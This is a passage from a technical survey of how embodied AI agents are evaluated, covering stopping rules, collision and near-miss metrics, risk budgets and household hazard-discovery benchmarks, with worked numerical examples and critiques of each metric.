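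where ε is the error rate the user is willing to accept. If a new scenario comes from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, its own value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. It is therefore no larger than h with probability at least 1 − ε, and in that case the agent never removes the correct option.

### An example with nine homes

Suppose a robot has to report how many burners are on. Its owners have calibrated it in nine homes. The strongest evidence against the correct option in each home was 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.21, 0.28, 0.36, 0.45 and 0.80. They accept an error rate of 0.2, so k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and h is the eighth value, 0.45. The table gives the model's probability for each option, followed by the evidence against that option.

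| View | Relevance | None | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstairs landing | 0.2 | 0.85 → 0.03 | 0.05 → 0.19 | 0.05 → 0.19 | 0.05 → 0.19 |
| Kitchen doorway | 0.6 | 0.50 → 0.30 | 0.35 → 0.39 | 0.10 → 0.54 | 0.05 → 0.57 |
| In front of the stove | 0.8 | 0.10 → 0.72 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 0.05 → 0.76 | 0.05 → 0.76 |

On the landing, the model assigns an 85 per cent probability to no burner being on, because burners are usually off. A rule based only on these probabilities might make the robot stop there and give the wrong answer. The conformal rule removes no options at this point because the view has low relevance. The doorway view then removes the last two options and the view of the stove removes "none", so the robot stops and reports that one burner is on.

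A stricter guarantee makes late stopping more likely. If the owners accept an error rate of only 0.1, k rises to 9 and h to 0.80, so even the view of the stove removes nothing and the robot searches until its budget runs out.

### What the guarantee promises

The method guarantees that the correct option stays on the list in at least a fraction 1 − ε of new scenarios, on average. This holds however poor the model is, because a model that often misreads images produces a high threshold, so the agent removes few options and searches for longer.

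Ren and colleagues say that an agent with one option left can be confident in it at the level 1 − ε, but the guarantee covers all episodes together, including those that end with several options left, so single-option answers can be wrong more often than ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and, out of 100 questions, the agent narrows the list to one option in 40 and runs out of steps with several options left in the other 60. The correct option can be missing from the list in 20 cases, and if all 20 are among the 40 single-option answers, half of those answers are wrong. If the steps run out or no option is left, the agent gives the model's preferred answer from the most relevant view, and that answer has no guarantee of its own.

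The guarantee also assumes that new scenarios, including the homes, questions and starting positions, come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios, and that the agent explores in the same way. A threshold set in tidy scanned homes may fail in a cluttered flat or in poor light, and the rule doesn't detect the change. In six trials with a real robot, Ren and colleagues set ε to 0.5 based on their simulated results. The robot answered four questions correctly, but the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these trials because a real building seen through a phone camera doesn't come from the same distribution as the simulated homes.

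The simulation experiments used 300 scenarios for calibration and 200 for testing. At a success rate of 58 per cent, the conformal rule used about 71 per cent of the step budget, while a plain threshold on relevance used 85 per cent. A rule that stopped once the model's probabilities were concentrated enough on one option did much worse, because the model often gave confident answers while facing an empty wall.

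Stopping at better times could not have raised success much further. Even agents that used the full budget answered only about 60 per cent of questions correctly, largely because the VLM misread images that showed the right object. When the researchers trained the model on 300 of the scenarios, success on the rest rose from 56.2 to 68.1 per cent.

### Stopping without answer options

The conformal rule needs a list of options, which people don't normally provide when they ask a robot a question. Ren and colleagues suggest having the model propose the options, plus an extra one for "not listed here". *Efficient EQA* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that doesn't need options. Its agent, EfficientEQA, uses an image-matching model to score how closely each view relates to the question. The agent keeps a running mean and standard deviation of these scores, and stops when a new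 view scores more than three standard deviations above the mean, but never before the tenth step. GPT-4o then answers from the five highest-scoring images.

They tested it on 100 HM-EQA questions with the options removed, and scored the answers with LLM-Match.

| Agent | Average steps | LLM-Match |
|---|---|---|
| Blind GPT-4o | – | 29.50 |
| Agent from *Explore until Confident* | 38.87 | 39.00 |
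| EfficientEQA, threshold of 1 standard deviation | 28.94 | 47.75 |
| EfficientEQA, threshold of 2 | 28.70 | 53.50 |
| EfficientEQA, threshold of 3 | 30.16 | 54.25 |

EfficientEQA took 22 per cent fewer steps than the earlier agent and scored 15 points higher. Much of the higher score may come from GPT-4o, since the earlier agent used a weaker model. The comparison of steps is also uneven. Cheng, Li and colleagues removed the predefined answer options, and they note that the earlier agent's method for stopping, conformal stopping, works only with such options. Two versions of the earlier agent that chose directions differently both averaged 38.87 steps, as one would expect if neither could stop early.

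EfficientEQA's rule has no guarantee. Cheng, Li and colleagues calculate that an ordinary view would exceed the threshold by chance less than 0.13 per cent of the time, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution with a known mean and spread. With only about ten earlier views to estimate these from, the figure is closer to 1 per cent. Their results also cast doubt on the assumption. With a threshold of one standard deviation, about one ordinary view in six should exceed it, so the agent should usually stop within a few steps of the tenth, but it averaged almost 29 steps.

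A view can also be highly relevant but insufficient, such as one of a stove with a pot hiding the knobs. And if the correct answer is that a room has no mirror, the agent may never see a view that stands out.

### What recent agents achieve

HM-EQA is still in use, and Cheng, Liu and colleagues list results from several years. Steps are a share of the budget.

| Agent | Accuracy | Steps |
|---|---|---|
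| Agent from *Explore until Confident* | 58.4% | 0.52 |
| MemoryEQA | 63.4% | 0.40 |
| GraphEQA | 63.5% | 0.20 |
| FAST-EQA | 69.2% | 0.65 |
| Qwen-RobotNav | 76.7% | 0.15 |
| ASENA, instructed to save steps | 72.2% | 0.11 |
| ASENA, designed to gather enough evidence | 78.8% | 0.22 |
| ASENA, after revising its own notes and programs | 81.2% | 0.25 |

The last two versions of ASENA are over 20 points more accurate than the 2024 agent and use less than half as many steps. FAST-EQA is about 11 points more accurate than the 2024 agent but uses more steps. The exact figures need some caution because the rows don't all cover the same questions, and the first row gives 0.52 of the budget, whereas Ren and colleagues report 0.71 for about the same accuracy. ASENA reached 81.2 per cent after revising its notes and programs on a pool of 398 of the 500 HM-EQA questions, so some of that score may reflect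 familiarity. The hand-designed version's 78.8 per cent is a safer guide. None of the rows is a blind baseline, although many of the questions have only two real options.

The improvement does not show that stopping rules are better, because the models that read the images have also improved. Many newer agents have dropped the calibrated threshold and ask the model whether it has enough information. Lee and colleagues ask this in a separate query so that it doesn't interfere with the choice of where to go next. *FAST-EQA* asks it only when the agent is facing a room relevant to the question the agent must answer, and acknowledges that GPT-4o's answers vary between runs and sometimes end the search too soon. *Prune-Then-Plan* cites evidence that VLMs are often overconfident, and calibrates the model's choice of frontier at each step.

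An agent that has memories of a place must also decide when to stop searching them. In one example from *Enter the Mind Palace*, an agent looking for a red backpack gave the same correct answer after retrieving 5 stored images instead of 15, and walked 5.7 metres instead of 6.6.

Further searching can't settle some questions. If a house has three lamps and someone asks whether "the lamp" is on, the agent should stop and say that it can't tell which one they mean. The conformal rule can't do this because it always ends in an answer. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tests this ability by having GPT-4o judge whether each response is a valid abstention. It reports recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the agent abstained, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were justified. An agent that always abstains has perfect recall, so readers need to consider both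 measures.

### Why an average number of steps can mislead

An agent can have a low average step count, or a low average path length, because it gives up early. *Embodied-BenchForge* averages steps over all episodes, including failures and timeouts, and limits each episode to 150 steps. Timing out in a fifth of episodes therefore adds 30 steps to an agent's average, while quitting those episodes immediately adds almost nothing.

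Reporting accuracy alongside the average number of steps helps, but the two figures can still hide agents that stop too early or too late. Suppose two agents each answer 100 questions, with a budget of 60 steps per question. Agent A answers every question after 30 steps and gets 60 right. Agent B answers half of them after 5 steps, getting 20 right, and the other half after 55 steps, getting 40 right. Both agents average 30 steps and 60 per cent accuracy.

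| Correct answers given by | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Agent B | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Agent B's early answers are mostly wrong, and it may have given its late ones long after it had the evidence. A is the better choice for someone who needs an answer within 40 steps, and B is the better choice for someone who needs it within 20.

Ren and colleagues found a case in which the ranking of two agents depends on the budget. Their agent chooses frontiers partly by asking the VLM which direction in the current view looks best and whether any is worth exploring. A version without the second question succeeded more often early on but improved less afterwards, because it got stuck in badly chosen places. A test with a single small budget would have favoured this version, although it was the worse explorer.

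FAST-EQA was more accurate than GraphEQA but used more than three times as much of the budget. The table doesn't show how accurate FAST-EQA would have been if it had stopped at 0.20 of the budget, but plotting each agent's accuracy against the budget used would. Steps also vary in length. On the same hardware, FAST-EQA needed 2.54 seconds per step and MemoryEQA needed 15.89, so FAST-EQA took more steps than MemoryEQA but only about a quarter of the time.

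### Predicting which episodes will fail

*GroundControl* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) evaluates signals meant to warn a robot's owner that its current search is going wrong, which averages cannot show. Each signal gives every episode an uncertainty score, and a good signal gives higher scores to the episodes that fail.

Benchmarks use a risk-coverage curve to measure how well an uncertainty signal predicts failure. The evaluator sorts the episodes from least to most uncertain and keeps only the first part of the list. Coverage is the share of episodes kept, and risk is the failure rate among them. Suppose five episodes, in order of rising uncertainty, end in success, success, failure, success and failure. As coverage grows from one episode to five, the risk is 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.40. The average, about 0.20, approximates the area under the curve. A perfect ranking would put both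 failures last and give an area of 0.13, so the signal's excess area is about 0.07. The evaluator subtracts the best possible area because even a perfect ranking has a large area when most episodes fail.

GroundControl's own score combines five features of how the agent's distance to the goal changes and how it moves:

- how far the distance departs from a steady approach, as estimated by a Kalman filter (a standard method for tracking a changing quantity), together with the filter's uncertainty and the agent's indecision over its actions (weight 0.30);
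- how little of the starting distance the agent has covered by the end (0.25);
- the share of steps that fail to bring it closer (0.20);
- how much of its movement towards and away from the goal cancels out (0.15);
- how often it reverses its previous action (0.10).

Darabi and colleagues tested it on 300 navigation episodes. These are the results for GPT-5-mini, the newest of the three models they used:

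| Signal | Area | Excess area |
|---|---|---|
| GroundControl | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Variety of actions used | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Share of invalid actions | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Changes between successive plans | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Random score | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Conformal score | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The conformal score here measures how far the distance to the goal departs from a simple extrapolation, and is unrelated to the stopping rule of Ren and colleagues. It ranked episodes worse than chance, probably because a stuck robot stays at the same distance from the goal, which is easy to extrapolate, so the robot appears safe.

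GroundControl's nearly perfect ranking is less impressive than it looks, because its second feature almost restates the outcome it is supposed to predict. GroundControl scores each episode after it has ended, using the true distance to the goal, and an episode counts as a success if the agent gets within a metre of the target. An agent that starts 5 metres away and succeeds has therefore covered at least four fifths of the distance, while one that ends more than a metre from the target has covered less. When Darabi and colleagues counted inefficient routes as a partial loss, GroundControl's lead over a simpler signal, the variety of actions, shrank to 0.22 against 0.23, and the simpler signal did better on two of the five groups of episodes.

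The paper suggests that a robot could use a running version of the score to try to recover above one threshold and halt above a higher one, but it does not test this. A robot looking for a stove doesn't know how far away the stove is, so it would need other signals. One such signal, the variety of the robot's actions, requires no map. It did nearly as well for GPT-5-mini but much worse for GPT-4o, an older model, with an excess area of 0.19.

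The risk-coverage curve does not depend on distance, so an evaluator could apply it to a question-answering agent's confidence when it stops. The curve would show how many questions the agent must hand back to a person to keep its error rate below 5 per cent.

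## How are collisions and near misses scored?

Neither the ordinary success rate nor SPL accounts for collisions. If a robot hits a table on its way to the stove and then stops in the right place, the episode counts as a success. The collision lowers SPL only if it makes the route longer, and often it doesn't. A robot that pushes against a desk for twenty steps before going around it gets almost the same SPL as one that goes around immediately.

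### Collision-free success

In *Improving Collision-Free Success Rate For Object Goal Visual Navigation Via Two-Stage Training*, Lian and Zhang (2025) propose a stricter definition of success for object navigation. The agent must stop with the target in view and within 1.5 metres, as usual, and must not have collided with anything on the way. The collision-free success rate is the share of episodes that meet this standard. Collision-free SPL uses the ordinary SPL formula, but Sᵢ is 1 only if the episode is a collision-free success.

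A robot that touches an obstacle even once scores 0 for the episode, so a robot that brushes one chair scores the same as one that hits furniture in every room.

Measuring how far scores fall under the stricter definition requires both the ordinary and the collision-free success rate for the same agent. Lian and Zhang report only the collision-free rate. Other papers report the ordinary success rate and the share of episodes with a collision, which together limit the collision-free rate to a range. If an agent succeeds in a share S of episodes and collides in a share C, its collision-free success rate is at least S − C, the value when every episode with a collision was successful. It is at most the smaller of S and 1 − C.

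*TANGO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both success and collision rates for a humanoid robot that follows instructions through simulated rooms with added obstacles. The system, also called TANGO, succeeded in 43.75 per cent of episodes and collided in 9.90 per cent, so its collision-free success rate is between 33.85 and 43.75 per cent. The strongest system it was compared with succeeded in 41.88 per cent and collided in 15.81 per cent, for a range of 26.07 to 41.88 per cent. Under the stricter definition, that system could lose anywhere from none to more than a third of its successes. The two ranges overlap, so the separate rates don't establish which system has more collision-free successes.

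### Training an agent to avoid collisions

Lian and Zhang argue that penalising agents for collisions during training makes them too cautious to reach their targets, so they divide training into two stages. In the first, which lasts a million episodes, the agent learns to find objects without a penalty for collisions. Meanwhile, a separate module learns from the agent's collisions to predict, from the camera image, whether moving forward will cause one. In the second stage, which lasts two million episodes, each collision reduces the agent's reward by 0.5 points. The module stops learning, and the agent now receives its prediction at every step.

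The experiments tested the method in AI2-THOR, a simulator with 120 rooms (kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms). The method raised the collision-free success rate by 2.1 to 8.5 percentage points in seven comparisons, and collision-free SPL by 0.9 to 3.1 points. The best agent's collision-free success rate rose from 70.5 to 74.4 per cent.

Lian and Zhang also compared the method with alternatives on one agent, L-sTDE. The full method raised the agent's rate from 60.0 to 65.3 per cent, while three other ways of avoiding collisions each added less than two points. The two stages without the prediction module gave 63.3 per cent, so most of the gain came from delaying the penalty. A version that had no penalty and kept training the module throughout exceeded 80 per cent in the training rooms but reached only 60.2 per cent in new ones. Lian and Zhang suggest that the agent came to depend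 on predictions that were nearly perfect in familiar rooms and less accurate elsewhere.

The measure combines finding the object with avoiding contact, so a higher score could come from either. In one example, the original agent gets stuck in front of a desk, and the retrained one goes around it and gets closer to the target. Without ordinary success rates, it isn't clear how much of the overall gain comes from fewer collisions in episodes that would have succeeded anyway.

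The method made a much larger difference on a real robot. In 15 trials across three indoor spaces, the agent had no collision-free successes without the method, one with a collision penalty alone, four with two-stage training but no collision prediction, and twelve with the full method. For these trials, however, the researchers replaced the image-based prediction with readings from a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. Part of the increase from four to twelve may therefore come from the better sensor, and the trials don't show that the robot can predict collisions from camera images in a real building.

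### What to divide a collision count by

Papers use the term "collision rate" for different quantities. In the simulated results above, it is the share of episodes with at least one collision, and *NavVerse* (Wu and colleagues) defines it the same way. A survey of robots controlled by models that turn images and text into actions, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), defines it as collisions per step, averaged over episodes. A collision rate of 0.05 could therefore mean that 5% of episodes had a collision or that there was, on average, one collision every 20 steps.

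Suppose two agents each complete 100 episodes. Agent A collides once in each of 20 episodes, and Agent B collides 20 times in a single episode. Both have 20 collisions, but 20 per cent of A's episodes include a collision, compared with 1 per cent of B's.

The other measures depend on how long the episodes and the contacts last. Suppose every episode takes 100 steps and covers 20 metres, except B's bad one, which takes 500 steps and covers 50 metres. Each of A's contacts lasts one step, and each of B's lasts ten.

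| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Total collisions | 20 | 20 |
| Episodes with a collision | 20% | 1% |
| Collisions per 100 steps, averaged over episodes | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Collisions per 100 metres | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Share of all steps spent in contact | 0.2% | 1.9% |

B looks much safer than A by the share of episodes, about equal by distance, and much worse by duration. Its per-step figure is low because all its collisions happen in one long episode, which counts no more than a short one. Someone sending the robot on one errand would probably prefer B, which is very likely to complete it without touching anything. An engineer would look for different faults in the two agents, perhaps a general tendency to take corners too tightly in A and a particular trap that B can't escape.

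The share of episodes with a collision also depends on the length of the routes. If a robot has one collision per 100 metres on average, at random points, it will complete about 90 per cent of 10-metre routes without a collision, but only 37 per cent of 100-metre routes. Dividing by distance removes this effect. On a real humanoid robot, Li, Chen and colleagues counted collisions per trial. TANGO averaged 0.40 on routes of about 10 metres and 1.07 on routes of about 30 metres, so the longer routes seem more dangerous. Per metre, however, the figures are nearly the same, at roughly 0.040 and 0.036. (These are approximate, since the robot did not complete every route.)

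A robot can also lower its collision rate without becoming safer. Driving laps in an empty room reduces collisions per metre, and turning on the spot reduces collisions per step.

### Contact that continues

All of these counts require a rule for where one collision ends and the next begins. If a robot scrapes along a wall for 3 metres, an evaluator could count one collision or one for every step. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *NeuronsGym*, an early attempt to solve this problem, measured distance instead of counting events. Their score, SFPL, which weights safety by path length, is

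SFPL = (1/N) × Σᵢ (distance travelled without contact in episode i) ÷ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the total distance the robot travelled. A robot that travels 10 metres and scrapes a wall for 2 of them scores 0.8. One that taps five chairs, staying in contact for 5 centimetres each time, scores 0.975, although a plain count would give it five collisions to the other's one.

Li, Hu and colleagues compared the score with collision counts on four recorded paths. Three paths had 12 to 14 collisions but scored from 0.73 to 0.84. The one with the fewest collisions scored lowest because the robot slid along obstacles. The fourth path scored about the same as the 0.84 path, despite having many more collisions.

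The score also captured contact that success rates missed. In one set of tests, real wheeled robots reached all their goals in a small arena, but the lowest SFPL was 0.49, meaning the robot was touching something for about half the distance it travelled. Each figure came from only two trials, so the comparisons between training methods are weak.

SFPL does not count contact that occurs while the robot is stationary. If a robot drives 10 metres without touching anything and then pushes against a cupboard for a minute, it still scores 1. Measuring the share of time in contact would register the pushing, but would give little weight to a brief, hard impact. A benchmark needs at least one measure of how often contact happens and one of how long it lasts.

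### Collisions, clearance and falls in NavVerse

A robot can also come dangerously close to something without touching it. To measure this, Wu and colleagues record the distance from the robot's base to the nearest obstacle or impassable surface at each step, and average it. They also report the share of steps the robot spends on surfaces suited to it, according to labels on the terrain. These are their results for finding objects, with a simulated four-legged robot:

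| Agent | Success | Episodes with a collision | Average clearance | Steps on suitable surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoliFormer | 5.8% | 36% | 0.72 m | 10% |
| UniNaVid | 11.6% | 31% | 0.81 m | 12% |
| SGImagineNav | 6.4% | 21% | 0.98 m | 16% |
| LongNav-R1 | 4.6% | 34% | 1.17 m | 13% |

LongNav-R1 kept the greatest average distance from obstacles but collided in more episodes than two of the other agents. Wu and colleagues describe it as safe in terms of clearance, but average clearance is a poor measure of near misses. If a robot stays 2 metres from everything for 99 steps and passes 1 centimetre from a person on the next, its average clearance is still 1.98 metres. The smallest distance in each episode, or the share of steps within a set distance of an obstacle, would show the near miss.

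If Wu and colleagues measure clearance from the robot's centre, the figures include its radius of 0.6 metres, and PoliFormer's average of 0.72 metres leaves only about 12 centimetres of free space. When the task was to find a place such as a restaurant, which always involves going outdoors, every agent had an average clearance of more than 1.5 metres and collided less often, with rates from 5 to 24 per cent. This may only reflect the extra space in streets. The surface scores are low for every agent, which could mean that they all choose poor terrain or that the labels are too restrictive.

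The collision rate leaves out contact with the ground, so it doesn't count falls. SGImagineNav had the lowest collision rate on both tasks, and Wu and colleagues say it has the strongest safety profile. But according to the breakdown of failures, it fell in 58 of its 150 indoor object searches, more than any other agent. PoliFormer fell in 41, LongNav-R1 in 32 and UniNaVid in 21. It is hard to call SGImagineNav the safest of the four, because a heavy robot falling over in someone's home is more dangerous than one brushing against a sofa.

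### Severity, expected cost and rare disasters

Li, Yin and colleagues object that a collision rate treats all collisions as equally serious. A robot that brushes a curtain and one that knocks over a child each add one collision to the total. The survey describes a benchmark called CostNav, which instead expresses results as a net value:

net value = revenue from completing the task − Σⱼ wⱼ × Cⱼ

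Each Cⱼ is a type of cost, such as collision damage, spilled cargo or lost time, and wⱼ is its weight. The score also counts some failures that involve no collision, such as turning so sharply that the robot spills its cargo. The score depends on the weights, and people may disagree about them, especially when the cost is an injury.

Averaging costs over episodes gives the expected cost, which can be the same for very different robots. Suppose one robot makes a scratch in 20 of its 100 episodes, and each scratch costs £2 to repair. Another robot has only one collision in 100 episodes, but it breaks a £40 vase. Both have an expected cost of £0.40 per episode. Tail risk describes how bad the worst outcomes are, for example as the average cost of the worst 5 per cent of episodes. This average is £2 for the first robot and £8 for the second, since the vase broke in one of its five worst episodes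 and the other four cost nothing.

Tail risk matters more when a collision could injure someone, but it is difficult to estimate. Wu and colleagues tested each agent on 327 object searches. An agent that had a serious crash once in every 1,000 searches on average would have about a 72 per cent chance of completing a test of that size without one. Benchmarks can partly compensate by including dangerous situations, such as narrow passages beside fragile objects, more often than a robot would normally meet them, but the resulting crash rates no longer describe ordinary use.

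### A fixed risk budget

Another approach is to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and compare how efficiently robots travel within that limit. Parimi and Williams (2025), in *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, use such a limit to plan routes for several robots at once. Their planner looks for the shortest routes whose total risk stays within a budget, Δ. In each position, the risk depends on the distance h to the nearest obstacle:

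risk = 2 − 2h ÷ r, if h is at most r, and 0 otherwise

In the indoor scenes, r is 1, so the risk falls from 2 at the point of contact to 0 at a distance of 1. Suppose a robot can reach the stove by two routes. The 12-metre route passes a glass cabinet at a distance of 0.25 for four steps, and the 20-metre route stays clear of everything. The risk is 1.5 for each step beside the cabinet, or 6 in total. The robot takes the short route if its risk budget is 8 and the long route if its budget is 5.

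When several robots share a budget, the planner first divides it among them, for example equally. If two robots share a budget of 8, each gets 4, which is too little for a robot that can reach its goal only by passing the cabinet. The planner can then transfer 2 from the other robot, provided that the other still has a safe enough route. Parimi and Williams tested two ways of making these transfers with teams of five and ten robots. As the budget increased, the robots took shorter routes and accepted more risk. No run succeeded when the shares were equal and the planner could not adjust them.

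A benchmark could use the same idea to compare navigation agents at several levels of risk, so that a fast, reckless agent would not automatically beat a slower, careful one. However, risk here is the sum of the robot's closeness to obstacles at each step, not the probability of a collision. Twenty steps at a distance of 0.95, without touching anything, add up to the same risk as one step in contact with an obstacle. The planner also chooses from a network of positions that it built from earlier experience, with estimated distances and risks between them. In an unfamiliar building, a robot would have to decide how much of its risk budget to use without knowing what risks lay ahead.

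### Simulator settings that hide contact

All of these scores depend on whether the simulator registers contact and lets it impede the agent. When an agent moves into a wall at an angle, a simulator that allows sliding cancels only the movement into the wall and keeps the movement along it. An agent that takes a 25-centimetre step at 30 degrees to the wall still moves about 22 centimetres, and at 10 degrees it loses less than half a centimetre. With sliding turned off, the same step leaves it stuck. Wu and colleagues warn that a robot that has learned to rely on sliding may collide with obstacles outside the simulator.

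Some simulators hide contact by moving the agent directly to its next position instead of making a simulated body walk there. Li, Chen and colleagues tested both methods with a simpler version of TANGO that plans only a path along the floor. Its success rate fell from 45.74 per cent when the simulator repositioned the robot to 26.67 per cent when the robot had to walk, and its SPL fell from 35.44 to 8.34 per cent. InternVLA-N1's success rate hardly changed, from 43.69 to 42.37 per cent, but its SPL fell from 35.74 to 22.50 per cent. These drops include the effects of walking problems as well as contact with obstacles, neither of which is visible when the simulator repositions the robot.

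Even a simulator that records contact can underestimate it. In a test by Li, Hu and colleagues, a robot trained without realistic friction or sensor noise was in contact with obstacles for 15 per cent of the distance it travelled in simulation and 62 per cent in the real arena. When they added both to the simulator, the figures were 20 and 49 per cent. A simulator that represents a humanoid as an upright cylinder also can't detect whether an arm would catch on a door frame.

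A collision score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the simulator let the agent slide along obstacles, what shape the simulated body had, and whether the robot had to move under its own power.

### Why a safety score needs a task score

A robot that never moves has no collisions, spends no time in contact, and keeps its starting clearance, so it is perfectly safe by those measures even though it never completes its task. Li, Yin and colleagues make the same point about robots that refuse every task, and recommend reporting the success rate alongside safety scores.

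A collision rate can be misleading without a success rate. In *TANGO*, Li, Chen and colleagues removed the component that keeps the robot's movements continuous from one planned sequence to the next. Success fell from 43.75 to 10.94 per cent, and collisions rose from 9.90 to 14.60 per cent of episodes. The strongest competing system had more collisions, at 15.81 per cent, but succeeded almost four times as often as the version without this component. A ranking by collisions alone would still put that version ahead of the competing system.

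Collision-free success avoids this problem, because a robot that stays still scores zero unless it starts at its goal. But a single combined score doesn't show why an agent loses points. The two imaginary robots below both have a collision-free success rate of 60 per cent over 100 episodes.

| | Success, no collision | Success with a collision | Failure, no collision | Failure with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
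| Cautious robot | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Reckless robot | 60 | 35 | 0 | 5 |

The cautious robot needs to get better at finding things, while the reckless one needs to avoid collisions. Someone with a house full of antiques would choose the cautious robot, but the reckless one might suit an empty warehouse. Publishing these four numbers would also let readers calculate the exact ordinary success rate, share of episodes with a collision, and collision-free success rate.

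When success and collision rates are only reported separately, readers can still rule out an agent that does worse than another on both. In the *NavVerse* object searches, SGImagineNav had more successes and fewer collisions than both PoliFormer and LongNav-R1, although it succeeded in only two more episodes than PoliFormer. UniNaVid succeeded most often and SGImagineNav collided least, so choosing between them depends on how many more collisions a user would accept for each extra success. UniNaVid also fell the least indoors, which strengthens the case for it.

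## How are agents tested on hazards they have not yet seen?

A robot can avoid hitting the furniture and still miss a shirt lying on a stove in the next room. Most safety tests for household agents don't cover this kind of failure, because they put the danger where the agent can't overlook it. In some tests, the danger is in the instruction, so a robot told to put a fork in the microwave can refuse without moving. A review, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), describes SafeAgentBench, which has 750 household tasks, 450 of them hazardous, and reports how often agents refuse the hazardous ones.

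Other tests show the danger in a picture. *EMBGuard* (2026) gives a model one image and one proposed action, and the model has to judge whether the action is risky and why. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test models on 1,632 tasks using frames from generated videos, and reject any frame in which a key object is hidden or blurred. A model has to choose the right kind of response (such as proceeding, refusing or asking a question), identify the risk and propose a workable way to handle it. On the single-image tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right response 72.6 per cent of the time, also identified the risk 69.6 per cent of the time, and met all the requirements 56.1 per cent of the time, the best score of any off-the-shelf model. Agents therefore make many mistakes even when the danger is clearly visible.

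When a hazard is out of view, an agent has to look around before it can act safely. A robot can correctly judge an empty hallway safe and still know nothing about the kitchen. The agent may also have seen the hazard earlier but no longer have it in view. In an example from *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents*, a robot waters a plant next to a power strip that it saw earlier, because the strip isn't in its current image. With only a forward camera, a planner using GPT-4o, an older model, completed 59 per cent of the paper's tasks on average but none of them safely.

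### SPOC: working safely in a place the agent has to search

SPOC hides the locations of the objects an agent needs for a household task. Kim and colleagues built it in the AI2-THOR simulator, where a language model controls a one-armed robot through 13 commands such as "go to", "open", "turn off" and "pour into". Some earlier benchmarks included a "find object" command that took the agent straight to objects it had never seen. In SPOC the agent can go only to objects it has already seen, so it may have to check several cupboards to find a bowl.

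The benchmark has 25 tasks, five for each type of hazard, and each task combines a chore that involves a risk with one that doesn't. A program checks two kinds of safety rule while the agent works. A step constraint requires a follow-up action within a limited number of steps, such as turning off a tap within three steps of turning it on. A state constraint requires something to be true before an action, such as a bowl being clean before the agent puts an apple in it. A task counts as a success only if the agent reaches every goal without breaking a rule.

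Whether the agent keeps to a step constraint can depend on the order in which it searches and acts. A robot that turns on the tap and then looks through three cupboards for the bowl will break the three-step limit, which it could have kept to by finding the bowl first.

When GPT-5 mini was given the safety rules in its instructions, its safe success rate was 36 per cent with the "find object" command and 24 per cent without it. The share of goals it reached also fell, from 51 to 39 per cent. Having to search therefore made the agent fail about three more of the 25 tasks. Kim and colleagues averaged three runs of each version, but 25 tasks are too few to measure the effect precisely.

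Leaving the rules out of the instructions had a much larger effect. The best of the ten models in the main comparison, o4-mini, fell from 28 per cent to 1.33 per cent, or one success in 75 attempts, and the other nine never succeeded. All ten are small or older models, so current ones may do better. The scores are also a weak measure of exploration, because failing to guess a rule is different from failing to find a tap. Some of the rules would be hard for anyone to guess, and even a careful person who turned off the tap on the fourth step would fail.

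Most of SPOC's hazards come from the robot's own actions, such as leaving an appliance on or a refrigerator open. The benchmark tests whether an agent can work safely while searching, but not whether it discovers dangers that were already there.

### HomeSafeBench: inspecting a room

*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can discover hazards they have not yet seen. The agent starts in a furnished room in the VirtualHome simulator and has to report every hazard it finds, without knowing how many there are. The hazards, such as a pillow on a stove, a microwave in a sink or a knife on a coffee table, cover fire, electric shock, falling objects, tripping and danger to children.

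The agent receives a first-person image before each action. It can walk one to five steps forward, turn, look up or down, report hazards or finish. It has 20 actions, including reports. The test set has 1,000 tasks in four rooms of one simulated home, with one to five hazards in each task.

The score combines precision, the share of the agent's reports that are correct, with recall, the share of the hazards in the room that it reports:

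F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A correct report must name the right type of hazard and the right object, and GPT-5.5 judges whether the agent's description matches. If a room has four hazards and the agent makes two reports, one of them correct, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.33.

| Inspector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall, trip hazards | Recall, fire hazards |
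|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person (50 tasks) | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 41.4 | 29.9 | 34.7 | 39.8 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4 | 31.2 | 30.8 | 57.1 | 9.0 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 58.9 | 17.8 | 27.3 | 37.0 | 8.1 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 45.7 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 35.5 | 18.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.8 | 14.0 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 17.2 |

Because precision is much higher than recall, Yao and colleagues conclude that models report too few hazards. This is true of most of the models but not of GPT-5.5, which missed more than two thirds of the hazards and was wrong in more than two thirds of its reports.

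F1 gives every hazard the same weight, so a banana on the floor counts as much as paper beside a lit stove. GPT-5.5 found 57 per cent of the trip hazards but only 9 per cent of the fire hazards. It is only four points behind Seed-2.0-Pro in F1, but the difference between them is much larger for fire hazards.

### What walking and looking around contributed

To measure how much exploring helped, Yao and colleagues took away some of the agents' actions. In one version, agents could turn and look up or down but not walk. In another, they could only report what they saw in a single fixed view. The comparison includes a small, roughly 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained on recorded inspections.

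| Agent | All actions | No walking | Fixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 23.0 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 34.7 | 22.8 | 17.8 |
| Trained small model | 45.3 | 29.2 | 24.8 |

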